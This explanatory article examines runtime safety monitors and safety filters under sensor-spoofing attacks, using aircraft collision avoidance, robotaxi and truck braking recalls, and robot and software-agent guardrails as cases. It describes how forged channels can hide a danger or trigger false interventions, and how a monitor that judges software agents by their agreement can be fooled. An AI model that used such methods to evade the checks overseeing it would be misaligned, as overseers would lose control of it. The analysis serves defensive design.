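The 2q condition assumes that the attacker might control any set of channels, but the designer often knows that the attacker can't control some of them. For example, someone with several phones can distort the data that phones send but cannot forge a counter inside a base station, so the counter is a trusted channel.

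Al-Eryani found that trusted channels make little difference until there are enough of them to determine the state by themselves, and then the limit on forged channels disappears. On the six-cell ring, two trusted counters were too few, and the network tolerated one forged channel. With three, it tolerated forgery of all six phone channels, because the monitor could determine the state from the counters alone.

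The counters' position matters as well as their number. Under the general condition, the network tolerated two forged channels with two counters in adjacent cells, but only one with two counters on opposite sides. Al-Eryani warns against turning this into a rule, since a different network could give the opposite result. Designers should therefore calculate the best positions rather than assume that spreading sensors out is best.

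A trusted channel prevents forgery, but an attacker can still stage a real danger by using phones to create traffic, which the counters will record correctly. In a separate simulation, the fallback kept the network safe when the attacker added up to two sessions per period but not when the attacker added five. The monitor predicted the overload and intervened correctly in both cases, but the fallback was too weak to handle the larger load.

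Al-Eryani also shows that a monitor cannot tolerate any forgery if it reads only messages from software agents and the attacker can reach everything behind those messages. Agreement between the agents is then weak evidence. The test version judged five agents by how well their reports agreed. When one agent was simply wrong, its trust score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. During the measurement attack, all five agents drew correct inferences from the data they received, and no score fell below 0.48 while the network went into overload.

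### How far the theorem reaches

The basic argument requires only that a safe situation and an unsafe one produce the same readings, so it also applies to nonlinear systems and to systems other than phone networks. The linear model allows an exact calculation of when two such situations exist, but that calculation is harder to extend to other machines.

All of Al-Eryani's results come from simulations, and the model approximates a network whose real behaviour is nonlinear and partly random. The figures for the five monitors and the trusted channels come from the six-cell ring. The result for different safety conditions has broader support because Al-Eryani repeated the test on 32 simulated networks. Defining safety by total load increased the number of forgeries that could be tolerated in 78 per cent of these networks, but never in those where the cells formed a one-way chain.

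Measurement noise weakens the theorem in one direction. Too little observability still makes safe and unsafe states indistinguishable, but enough observability no longer guarantees that the monitor can separate them. For the preferred monitor, Al-Eryani derives a replacement condition:

γ ≥ 2v ÷ (τ − τ₀)

Here v is the limit on the noise, τ₀ is the deviation up to which the learned controller should be free to run, and τ is the deviation at which the monitor intervenes. The margin γ measures how clearly a safety-relevant difference still shows after any 2q channels are removed. In the simulated network, γ was 0.913, τ₀ was 0.20 and τ was 0.30. Noise of 0.03 requires a margin of 0.6, which the network has. Noise of 0.1 requires a margin of 2, which is more than the network has, so an attacker could cause needless handovers.

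This also makes a simple count of tolerable forgeries unreliable. When Al-Eryani estimated the model from simulated data, an error of about 0.14 per cent raised the apparent count from one to three, although γ barely changed. The extra tolerance would not hold in practice, because it relied on differences far too faint to detect through real noise.

The attack that hides an overload requires an accurate model of the network. The forgery left detectable traces in 92 per cent of trials when the attacker's model had a 1 per cent error, and in 76 per cent when the error was 0.5 per cent. Such traces are less help against false interventions, because a fail-closed monitor hands over control when it finds conflicting data, and an attacker who wants a handover may not mind leaving them.

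The theorem also assumes that the attacker controls the same channels throughout. This assumption is common, and *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) makes it too. Fawzi and colleagues defend it by arguing that taking over a sensor usually takes much longer than estimating the state. That is reasonable if the attacker has to break into each sensor, but less so if the attacker can point a laser or a transmitter at a different one. Al-Eryani reports that an attacker who keeps changing channels can defeat some configurations that withstand an attack on fixed channels.

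### Keeping every plausible state safe

Control engineering researchers have reached a similar design using barrier functions. A barrier function h(x) is positive inside the permitted region and falls to zero at its edge. The safety filter allows a command only if h at the next step is at least (1 − γ) times its current value, where γ is now a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. With γ at 0.05, the machine can use at most 5 per cent of its remaining margin in one step, so it slows as it nears the edge.

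When the true state is uncertain, *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) requires the command to satisfy this rule for every plausible state. The paper simulates a vehicle with eight sensors, two for its position and two for its speed along each of two axes. The attacker forged the readings from three of them. The filter was left with four plausible states and could not identify the true one. It still found commands that kept all four inside the permitted square and stayed close to what the controller had requested.

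Sometimes no command is safe in every plausible state. If the vehicle could be either at the left edge and moving left or at the right edge and moving right, a command that is safe in one case may be unsafe in the other. The method also has to examine many combinations of sensors, which may be too slow for large systems.

In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) tested the approach on a real drone inside a virtual fence six metres square. They altered one of two copies of the drone's position data in software, without attacking a physical sensor. An ordinary filter let the drone leave the square when they froze the reading, scaled it down or shifted it by 1.5 metres, but not when they added random noise. The new filter kept the drone inside in all four tests.

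The tests also show that that protection can make the filter intervene too early. A frozen position reading conflicts with speed readings that show the drone moving, so the filter can eventually discard it. A constant shift conflicts only with the other position reading, and the filter cannot tell which of the two is right. It has to keep both positions inside the fence, so it turns the drone back about 1.5 metres early on one side. The researchers observed a more cautious path there. This is a mild false intervention, since the filter was protecting the drone from crossing a fence that was still some distance away. If no command is safe for every plausible state, the filter orders the drone to stop moving.

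*Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends these methods from linear to nonlinear systems by enclosing the plausible states in regions of limited size and adding a safety margin to cover each region.

Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, consider a different attacker, who can alter all the data from a camera or other sensor, but only slightly. Their filter calculates every state that a neural network might have reported without the alteration, then chooses the command that is best in the worst case. In a flight simulator, altered images steered a taxiing aircraft off the runway without the filter, but not with it. At one point the range of possible positions extended beyond the runway's edge, and the filter ordered the sharpest possible turn away from that edge.

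The filter intervenes more where small changes to the data could cause large errors, so it is cautious only where it needs to be. But its guarantee holds only for attackers limited to small changes, and does not cover someone who can add an entire aircraft or pedestrian to the data.

*Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) proposes making small probing movements to gather more information when it is unclear which sensors to trust. The method relies on nonlinear behaviour, because in a linear system a known movement shifts every plausible state in the same way and leaves the differences between them unchanged.

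### The same problem in collision avoidance

No theorem in these papers covers TCAS II or ACAS X, but the argument about identical readings applies to both. A collision avoidance system has several measurements of another aircraft, but it decides on a resolution advisory (RA) mainly from the aircraft's distance and altitude. It gets both from the replies to its interrogations, so anyone who can forge the replies controls both.

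Distance and altitude therefore count as one independent channel. ACAS Xa's check on ADS-B broadcasts does not add another, because it relies on the same replies. The system works out whether a collision is near only from signals that appear to come from the other aircraft, so it cannot tolerate even one forger with suitable equipment.

The direction of the replies is harder to forge, but it does not show an aircraft's distance or altitude, and a real aircraft could be in the same direction as the forger. Under Al-Eryani's weaker condition, the measurement that is hardest to forge is not enough to establish whether there is a danger.

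A better decision rule cannot distinguish a real aircraft on a collision course from a forged one with exactly the same signals. ACAS X chooses its advisories differently from TCAS II, but it too must issue a resolution advisory (RA) in both cases or in neither. If it ignored the signals, it would miss real aircraft.

Actual forgeries may be imperfect. After the Washington alerts, investigators could use the false aircraft's constant altitude and the direction of its signals as clues, because they had data from eight aircraft and months to study it. A single crew has data from one aircraft and less than a minute. The clues show that the forged danger could be told from a real one in principle, but not that an airliner could have done so in time.

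An independent measurement could help a monitor tell a forged danger from a real one. The controllers' radar at Washington provided one, but the collision avoidance systems did not receive it. It would have helped only if the radar could reliably detect a real aircraft there, including one whose transponder had failed. Otherwise an empty radar screen could mean either that the aircraft was false or that the radar had missed it.

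## What a false intervention makes the system do and what it costs

At Washington in March 2025, each false resolution advisory (RA) went to a pilot, who then moved the controls. Most runtime monitors act without a person in between. If a Simplex monitor receives forged data showing an obstacle, it hands control to the fallback immediately, and the machine brakes, lands or turns away before anyone can check the data. The consequences depend on the fallback, since a robot arm can usually stop where it is and an airliner in flight cannot.

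### Who can refuse an intervention

Pilots carry out most RAs themselves, although some autopilots fly them. The rules require crews to comply, but compliance is only 65 to 70 per cent according to FAA figures, so some false RAs will not change the aircraft's path. This is weak protection, because crews cannot tell a forged aircraft from a real one. If they refuse false and real RAs equally often, they avoid some needless manoeuvres but also ignore some real threats.

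A car driver has a better basis for overriding a false intervention, since an empty road is easy to see. In June 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed an investigation of "phantom braking" that covered 695,000 Tesla cars. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), reports to NHTSA and Tesla involved about 25,900 vehicles. Typically, a car at highway speed lost 10 to 20 miles an hour within one to three seconds, with no vehicle ahead in its lane. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to cancel the braking. The cars did not come to a complete stop, and NHTSA identified no collisions.

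The braking came from Tesla's cruise control and Autopilot software, not from the separate emergency braking system, so these were errors of the main controller. They still show how much a person who can see clearly and override the system can reduce the harm from a false stop. A driverless taxi has nobody at the accelerator to do this.

A system that needs a person's consent fails when the person cannot give it. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in flight in 2016. He could not respond to the cockpit warning to pull up or to his instructor's repeated radio calls, and he survived because the safety system flew the aircraft without his input.

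Without a person to end it, a false intervention lasts as long as the monitor's release rule allows. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. An unlatched monitor returns control once the apparent danger has passed, so a forged reading has an effect only while it continues. But the machine may switch rapidly between controllers, which wears out parts and jolts passengers. A latched monitor keeps the fallback in control until a separate condition is met, such as a person inspecting the machine. A forged reading that lasts a second could put a machine out of service until somebody reaches it.

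### What makes a fallback harmless

Hobbs and colleagues describe a good fallback as one that brings the machine to a state it can hold indefinitely without breaking a rule, such as a car at rest or a spacecraft in a safe orbit.

The proof that such a state is safe covers only the rules the designers wrote down. A car stopped in a motorway lane satisfies a rule against frontal collisions because it will never hit the obstacle in front of it, but a lorry could still hit it from behind. Hobbs and colleagues therefore add a requirement, which they call innocuity, that an intervention have no unacceptable effect on the larger system around it.

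Here, a fallback counts as harmless if it causes only minor problems when the danger was not real, in every situation where the monitor might use it. Reopening a lift's doors nearly meets this standard. Hobbs and colleagues point out that doors reopening for nobody are a minor problem, because people can nearly always take the stairs, whereas doors that close on a person can injure them. The designer can therefore set the sensor to react to almost anything, but the choice is rarely this easy for other machines.

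| Machine | Typical fallback | Likely cost if the danger is false |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner | Climb, descend or level off | Leaves its planned path; controllers may have to redirect other traffic |
| Fixed-wing drone | Fly in a circle | Delay and lost battery charge |
| Car | Brake, or pull over and stop | A short delay on an empty street, a possible rear-end collision in traffic |
| Robot arm | Stop where it is | Lost time and sometimes a ruined task |
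| Software agent | Refuse the action | A lost request or a half-finished task |

The airliner's fallback is the least harmless of these. Any RA that changes its path moves it through airspace that controllers have planned for other uses. The average displacement was 590 feet in the simulations of ACAS X, and at Washington three crews abandoned their landings. An airliner that breaks off an approach has to rejoin the landing queue, which also disrupts aircraft that received no alert.

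The monitor's design also affects how disruptive a false intervention is. If a false obstacle appears far away, a Simplex monitor may order full braking where a minimal filter would only slow the car slightly. If it appears close, both brake hard.

### Cars that brake for nothing

Automatic emergency braking resembles the monitors on learned controllers because it is a separate system that overrides the main controller, in this case a human driver. NHTSA's files on three manufacturers give some idea of what happens when it brakes without good reason. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026) contains Hyundai's account of a recall it decided on in May 2026. *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) concerns two Honda models, and *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) heavy trucks made by Daimler.

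| Vehicles | Number covered | Reports | Reports of a crash | Crash reports as a share of all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz | 421,078 | 376 | 4 | 1.1% |
| Honda Insight and Passport | about 295,000 | 475 | 3 | 0.6% |
| Daimler trucks | about 250,000 | 347 | 24 | 6.9% |

The last column probably overstates the danger of a single needless braking, because drivers have a strong reason to report a crash, but most never report a brief tug from the brakes. Daimler told NHTSA that the vast majority of false activations in its trucks were very short and reduced the speed by about five miles an hour.

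Still, the truck reports include 13 with an alleged injury and one with a death. A higher share of the truck reports may involve crashes because it is difficult to brake a heavy vehicle suddenly among other traffic, or because haulage companies report only the serious cases. NHTSA says all 347 reports "may relate" to the defect, and in October 2025 it moved the case to a more detailed engineering analysis.

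The truck investigation also suggests that the rate of needless braking depends on the braking system. NHTSA found similar failure rates in three versions of Daimler's own braking system, but a significantly lower rate of claims for another supplier's system on the same truck models.

Some of these interventions were nuisance alarms rather than false interventions. Hyundai attributed the problem to conservatively tuned camera software, which made the brakes respond to vehicles ahead earlier than drivers expected, and its remedy was to retune the software. In the four reported crashes, vehicles following closely hit the Hyundai from behind. Honda suggested some customers had not understood the system's limits, and some owners said dealers had described the braking as normal.

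Driverless cars provide a better count of events because their software logs them. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2022 after other vehicles rear-ended Cruise robotaxis. The CarComplaints article *Cruise Driverless Car Recall Closes Sudden Braking Investigation* reports that the agency found 7,632 hard-braking events, which contributed to 10 crashes, or about one for every 760 events. Four of the crashes injured vulnerable road users, a category that includes pedestrians and cyclists. NHTSA selected the events by how sharply the car slowed, so they may include braking for real hazards, and the ratio for needless braking alone could differ.

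At Zoox, another robotaxi company, the driving software may have "incorrectly anticipated a collision" and braked harder than necessary, according to NHTSA. Zoox had updated the software on all affected vehicles by November 2024. In both companies' cars, the braking came from the automated driving system as a whole, and the public descriptions do not attribute it to a separate monitor.

None of these cases involved a known attacker, so they are evidence about the consequences of needless braking but not about how easily an outsider could cause it. They suggest that a single event seldom leads to a crash, but that is an average over the traffic that happened to be nearby. An attacker could trigger braking at a more dangerous moment, so the ratios do not set an upper limit on the harm.

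A car that stops and stays stopped creates a different risk. In its Cruise investigation, NHTSA found that this risk depends heavily on where the car is and how easily other drivers can see it, for example by its hazard lights, according to GM Authority's *NHTSA Closes Investigation Regarding Cruise AV Hard Braking Issues* (2024). The same stop ordered by a monitor therefore carries a different risk on a quiet side street than just beyond the crest of a hill.

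### Robot arms and software agents

A protective stop is a halt that a robot's safety system triggers, for example because a person has come within reach. For an arm bolted to the floor, stopping is a nearly harmless fallback, since an arm at rest is unlikely to hurt anybody. The main loss is the work the arm was doing.

A needless stop can do more than waste a few seconds. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robots that learn, point out that a failed attempt can break something or put the robot in a position where its original plan no longer works. People often have to reset the robot before it can try again. A needless stop can have the same result. If an arm halts while pouring a liquid, part of the liquid is in each container, and a controller trained on uninterrupted pours may be unable to finish, even though the arm still works.

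Recent robot studies report few interventions. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) turned written laboratory rules, such as a ban on mixing hydrochloric acid with bleach, into monitors for a robot in a simulated laboratory. The monitors checked each action a learned controller proposed and could allow, change or block it. Across the main set of tasks, the intervention rate was at most 0.5 per cent, and the robot's success rate did not fall.

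The rate of false interventions was higher in a harder test, in which the software had to interpret rules from a source it had not seen in training. It averaged 11.3 per cent before the researchers adapted the language model that interpreted the rules, and 6.2 per cent afterwards. Unsafe events also fell, from 39.5 to 23.8 per cent, so interpreting the rules better reduced both kinds of error. But monitors built from correct interpretations still produced four false positives in a separate set of 30 safe scenarios.

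None of these tests included an attacker, so the 0.5 per cent figure measures how often ordinary conditions in a simulated laboratory set off the monitors. If an attacker could forge the readings of each container's contents, the rate would depend on how often they did so.

The same limit applies to false-alarm rates that rest on a mathematical proof. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, designed a monitor that follows a learned danger score as a machine operates. If the machine behaves as its designers assumed, the score should not rise on average. The monitor starts with a running total M of 1 and updates it at each step:

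M(new) = M(old) × (1 + λδ)

Here δ is the latest change in the score, and λ is a nonnegative weight that the monitor sets before it measures that change. An isolated rise has little lasting effect on M, but a steady series of rises compounds. The monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alarm probability the designer accepts. If the score does not rise on average, the probability that a run triggers any alarm is at most α. With α set at 5 per cent, the alarm threshold is 20, and a robot that makes 100 runs a day should have no more than five false alarms a day on average.

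This proof only accounts for chance. Forged readings could make the score appear to rise steadily while the machine behaves normally, and the assumption behind the 5 per cent would no longer hold for the data the monitor receives. An alarm in this design means that the danger score has become unreliable, which does not necessarily mean that an accident is near. Whether to stop the machine on that evidence is a separate decision that should take into account the consequences of stopping.

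Blocking a software agent's action often does little harm, because the agent can try another route or a person can approve the action. A block in the middle of a task does more harm. If an agent cancels a hotel booking and is then blocked from making the new one, its user is worse off than if it had never started. Designers can reduce this harm by having the guardrail check the whole plan before the first step or by making each step reversible, but some actions, such as sending a message, cannot be undone.

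### When many machines stop at once

On Saturday, 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across San Francisco. At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that nearly a third of the city lost power, and attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of disabled lights.

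Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a request to the company's remote staff to confirm that it should proceed. In statements quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Waymo said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, and acknowledged that a "concentrated spike" in requests had delayed responses, which added to the congestion.

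The 7,000 crossings show that the cars could usually handle a dark signal, but calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many cars stalled and how long each one waited.

Asking a person to confirm a doubtful decision is a sensible precaution when requests are occasional and unrelated. It works badly when one cause affects the whole fleet, because requests can then arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 30 arrive. The queue grows by 10 a minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting, and a car that joins then will wait 15 minutes.

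According to the county transportation authority's (SFCTA) account of a later city hearing, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered the emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. Waymo apologised for the disruption. It told the hearing that the surge in requests had also slowed its answers on the phone line for emergency crews, so the crews had trouble reaching the company when they needed it to move a car.

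Some of the robotaxis were blocking each other. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the company's software and remote staff treat each car as independent.

Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reports. It also planned a software update to let the cars cross dark intersections "more decisively". The update should reduce needless stops, but a human will check fewer crossings.

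The power cut is evidence about the harm caused when many machines stop together. It does not show that an attacker could stop them, because nobody attacked the cars and the traffic lights really were dark. In the traffic-cone protests of 2023, people stopped robotaxis deliberately, but each cone immobilised only one car.

When many machines stop at once, the total harm can exceed the sum of what each stop would cause alone. Traffic can pass one stopped car, but several can close a street. An emergency landing site that is safe for one drone may be dangerous if 20 approach it together. A designer who tests a fallback on one machine at a time will miss this problem.

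Inputs that reach many machines, such as radio broadcasts, are the most likely to cause simultaneous false interventions. A fault in a guardrail shared by thousands of users can also block all their agents at once.

### A safety net that ranks preventing crashes last

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which saved the unconscious F-16 pilot, has three main requirements, in order of precedence: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that this order may seem counter-intuitive for a collision avoidance system, but they report that it was critical to the system's acceptance. A pilot who does not trust the system can switch it off and lose its protection.

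To do no harm, Auto GCAS must let the pilot interrupt a recovery, and it must not start one during aerial refuelling or when the aircraft is flying too slowly to complete the manoeuvre. It must also stay inactive if equipment it depends on has failed. For example, if a faulty navigation unit gave the wrong attitude, the recovery could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

To avoid interfering, the system must stay inactive during landing and let the pilot turn it off. The pilot can also choose a smaller safety margin for low flying, which gives less protection. The third requirement, to recover the aircraft when its predicted path meets the terrain, applies only within these limits.

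The designers also needed a measurable definition of interference. They measured how many seconds before the last possible moment the system acted, defining that moment as the point when a recovery would just touch the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started an aggressive recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. From the results, the designers set a threshold of 1.5 seconds. If the system acts with less than 1.5 seconds left, the intervention does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

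Acting so late reduces false interventions, because a hazard has to appear almost unavoidable before the system responds. But a late recovery has to be violent. The F-16 rolls level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Fighter pilots train for this, but it could badly injure airline passengers. An airliner's system therefore has to act earlier and more gently, when a collision is less certain.

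Learned controllers further complicate this ranking. Auto GCAS fails open: if its own equipment is faulty, it leaves the pilot in control. That is reasonable when a trained pilot is flying and is normally conscious. If a monitor on a learned controller did the same, it would leave an unverified program in charge without protection, and an attacker who could imitate a fault could disable the monitor. A fail-closed monitor would hand control to the fallback, so the attacker could stop the machine by imitating the same fault. Failing closed is usually better for a robot arm that can safely stop, but with a drone over a crowd or a car in fast traffic, either choice could hurt someone.

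## What repeated false alarms do to trust in a safety net

A false climb or descent is usually over within a minute, but the crew may then switch the collision avoidance system to traffic advisories (TAs) only, or to standby, which gives no alerts. Either change leaves the aircraft with less protection for the rest of the flight.

### Thirty pilots in a simulator

The ACAS X simulations described earlier assumed pilots who obeyed every instruction. In a separate experiment, reported in *A View from the Cockpit* (2020), Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues studied what real pilots do, using 30 airline pilots currently or recently qualified on the Airbus A320. Each pilot flew a practice flight of about half an hour, then three more flights with an attack on a different system each time: collision avoidance, the ground proximity warning, and the radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway.

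On the simulated collision avoidance flight, the researchers used false aircraft to try to trigger ten alerts, in the same sequence for every pilot. They expected pilots to follow three or four resolution advisories (RAs) and then reduce the alert level.

All but one of the 30 pilots followed the RAs while the system was in its normal mode. But 26 eventually switched it to a lower setting, after an average of 4.5 RAs. Some chose TA-only mode first, then switched to standby because the TAs kept coming.

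| Final setting | Continued on route | Made extra avoidance manoeuvres | Returned to departure airport | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (TAs and RAs) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| TAs only | 10 | 3 | 2 | 15 |
| Standby | 8 | 3 | 0 | 11 |

Three of the four pilots who stayed in normal mode also thought the alerts were spurious, but considered giving up the RAs too risky. The fourth did not know the simulator offered a TA-only setting.

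Afterwards, 29 pilots reported at least some distrust of TCAS, and 28 thought the attack had made the flight less safe. Of the 26 who had turned the system down, 22 said they would not trust it later in the flight. One pilot compared the alerts to "crying wolf" because they came so often that a crew might stop believing them but still could not refuse to act.

Most of the pilots worked out that the aircraft were not real. The intruders behaved oddly, air traffic control could not see them, and there were far too many, since some pilots said they normally get one RA a year at most. These clues built up over time, so they are consistent with EUROCONTROL's view that a crew cannot recognise a false RA in real time. Even after recognising the attack, the pilots could not tell whether the next RA would be false too. They had no checklist for spurious TCAS alerts, and many described turning the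 system down as a trade-off between losing protection and being too distracted to fly properly.

The other two attacks suggest that pilots stop using a system more readily when they have another source of the same information. Twelve pilots switched off the ground proximity warning, and most of them were confident of their position relative to the terrain. When the landing beam was false, 26 pilots abandoned their first approach, and most then landed using a different aid. The cockpit has no such substitute for TCAS, and the pilots rated the attack on it as the most disruptive.

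The experiment has several limits. Each pilot flew alone, with the experimenter pressing buttons on request, and 26 of the 30 felt at least somewhat limited by the set-up. The pilots knew the study was about cyber security, which may have made them quicker to suspect an attack. To cause ten alerts in half an hour, an attacker would have to cover a large area, and Smith and colleagues thought a nation state was the most likely to be able to do this. The researchers measured distrust only during the flight, so the results do not show whether a pilot would still distrust TCAS a week later.

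### When the lost protection outlasts the attack

An attacker on the ground can reach a passing aircraft only briefly. But if the crew respond by switching to TA-only mode, which gives traffic advisories but no resolution advisories, the aircraft remains without resolution advisories after it has flown out of range. The crew may leave the system in this mode by accident, because the traffic display still shows the surrounding aircraft. They would probably notice if the system were in standby, because the display would be empty.

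In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, EUROCONTROL analysts Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used radar recordings to check the TCAS mode on 122,068 airline flights in Europe over 14 days. On 696 of them (0.6 per cent), TCAS reported TA-only mode for at least five minutes above about 10,000 feet. The analysts believe that most of these crews had selected the mode by mistake, though some of the reports probably came from faulty equipment.

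The added danger to a single flight is small. The same project recorded 1,256 initial RAs in just over nine million flight hours, or about one every 7,000 hours. An aircraft that spent its last two hours in TA-only mode would have about one chance in 3,500 of missing a real RA, and most RAs involve aircraft that would not have collided anyway. Other aircraft would still receive RAs against it, but their systems could not coordinate a manoeuvre with it.

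That estimate assumes normal traffic. During an attack, false manoeuvres would move aircraft out of their assigned positions, and several crews in the same area might have turned their systems down. If two of these aircraft met, neither would have RAs. In the modelling cited earlier, the collision risk for such a pair is about 62 times the risk when both aircraft have TCAS and follow it. The weakened safety net is therefore likely to matter more than the first false manoeuvre when an attack affects many aircraft at once, or when crews remain distrustful long afterwards.

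### When people stop believing an alarm

Research on alarms distinguishes compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which means carrying on with other work while it is silent. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, explain that false alarms reduce compliance (the "cry wolf" effect), whereas missed dangers reduce reliance. For example, a driver may be slow to brake at a warning if the car has often given false ones, and is more likely to keep watching the road if the car once failed to warn of a real obstacle.

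The simulator pilots fit this pattern only in part. They lost trust, but they kept complying until they changed the mode. They may have kept complying because the rules require crews to follow an RA. A pilot who can't ignore an individual alert can still turn the alerts off, which also removes the real ones.

False alarms don't always have this effect. A 2009 analysis examined 497 conflict alerts, which warn controllers that two aircraft may come too close, at five air traffic control facilities. It found that 47 per cent were false, yet controllers at the facilities with higher rates of false alerts were no more likely to ignore an alert or respond late. One possible reason is that controllers can use the radar picture to judge each alert for themselves, which pilots can't do with an intruder they can't see.

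The false-alarm rate can be much higher than 47 per cent. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) covers 11 months of conflict alerts in West African upper airspace. Expert reviewers classified 313 of the 315 alerts, more than 99 per cent, as false. Controllers may come to disregard alerts in such conditions, according to the full paper. They have little reason to heed alerts that are almost always false, but the count alone does not show that these controllers disregarded them.

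None of these alarms came from an attacker. False alerts in ordinary operations are often spread over months and have causes that staff can learn to recognise, such as a known software fault. The simulated attack was designed to trigger a false alert about every three minutes. Findings about ordinary false alerts may not predict how people react to an attack like this.

### How often pilots follow real RAs

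Judging trust also requires a baseline for what crews do when nobody is attacking them. Michalski and Drozdowski examined 1,176 RAs that lasted at least eight seconds and compared each aircraft's vertical speed with the one its RA required. Their two methods gave very different results. The figures below are for eight seconds after the RA began and exclude RAs that only told the crew to avoid certain vertical speeds.

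| Response | Strict method | Method allowing for reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | Not a separate category | 9% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The strict method requires the aircraft to be close to the required vertical speed by then, whatever its vertical speed when the RA began. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet a minute when it receives an RA to descend. If the pilot takes the permitted five seconds to react and then manoeuvres at the standard rate, the aircraft will still be climbing slowly after eight seconds. The strict method counts this as a failure, although the pilot has responded correctly. It also counts an aircraft as moving in the opposite direction if it is still climbing after an instruction to level off, even if the crew have begun to slow the climb. The second method corrects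 for both problems, so its figure of 1 per cent is the better estimate of how many crews manoeuvred the wrong way.

Even by the more generous method, crews properly followed only 29 per cent of RAs to climb and 34 per cent of RAs to descend. Crews showed no measurable response to almost a quarter of each type. The FAA figures show much higher compliance, at 65 to 70 per cent, but they were published without a definition of compliance, so different methods may explain part of the gap.

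In a simulator study by Pritchett and Fleming (2013), *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, the compliance rate depended heavily on how compliance was defined. On average, pilots complied for 96.6 per cent of the time that a resolution advisory was in force, but they complied fully from start to finish in only 68 per cent of runs.

Surveys give different figures. Earlier estimates of the share of RAs that pilots do not follow ranged from 1 to 35 per cent, according to *TCAS RA Survey*, a page on the aviation safety reference site SKYbrary. The study based on the survey, which collected 3,800 voluntary replies from pilots in 90 countries, put the share at around 11 per cent. Radar records weak responses, but pilots may not remember or report them as failures to follow an RA.

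These figures show that the collision avoidance system already provides less protection than it could, because crews sometimes fail to comply. An attack that made crews more reluctant to comply would reduce that protection further. The figures don't measure distrust, though, because Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate why crews failed to comply. The reasons could include surprise, poor training or a belief that they had the other aircraft in sight.

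### Who could weaken a runtime monitor

A runtime monitor that acts automatically doesn't depend on a pilot's trust, but people still decide whether it runs and how sensitive it is. An operator tired of rescuing stopped robots might disable the monitor. An engineer might raise its threshold, or a company might set a target for fewer stops without specifying how staff should meet it.

An engineer's change can reach a whole fleet in the next software update and stay there for years, whereas a pilot's decision affects one aircraft, usually for one flight. The engineer's change may also look like an ordinary improvement. Hyundai retuned its camera software to remedy needless emergency braking, and after the San Francisco power cut Waymo changed its software so that its cars would cross dark junctions more decisively. Neither company was responding to an attack, and both had sound reasons. But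 if an attacker had caused the needless stops, the same changes could have made the cars less sensitive to real hazards.

Raising a monitor's threshold to reduce false alarms can also delay its response to real faults. The monitor designed by Cao, Wu and colleagues adds up evidence of danger and raises the alarm when the running total reaches a threshold. Cutting the permitted false-alarm probability from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would require raising that threshold from 20 to 100. If a real fault makes the total grow by 10 per cent at each step, the monitor would then raise the alarm after 49 steps instead of 32. At ten steps a second, the extra delay is 1.7 seconds, during which a car moving at 20 metres a second travels 34 metres. The higher threshold might not stop an attacker, who could keep forging readings for a little longer.

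### The braking that Uber held back

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car controlled by Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The most detailed account, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes two decisions that had limited the car's emergency braking, only one of which concerned false alarms.

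Uber's engineers worried that their software would detect nonexistent hazards and make the car swerve or brake violently, so they added a feature called action suppression. When the software calculated that only hard braking could prevent a collision, it delayed braking for one second, without warning the human operator, so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. If braking within the software's limits could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. It did not brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact.

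The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and suppression delayed its response by one of those seconds. The operator was looking down at her phone until about one second before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

Uber's second decision was to have Volvo's emergency braking, a safety net separate from Uber's own software, switch off whenever the automated system was driving. The two companies explained that their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and that the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. This was a compatibility problem, and there is no evidence that Uber disabled Volvo's system because of false alarms.

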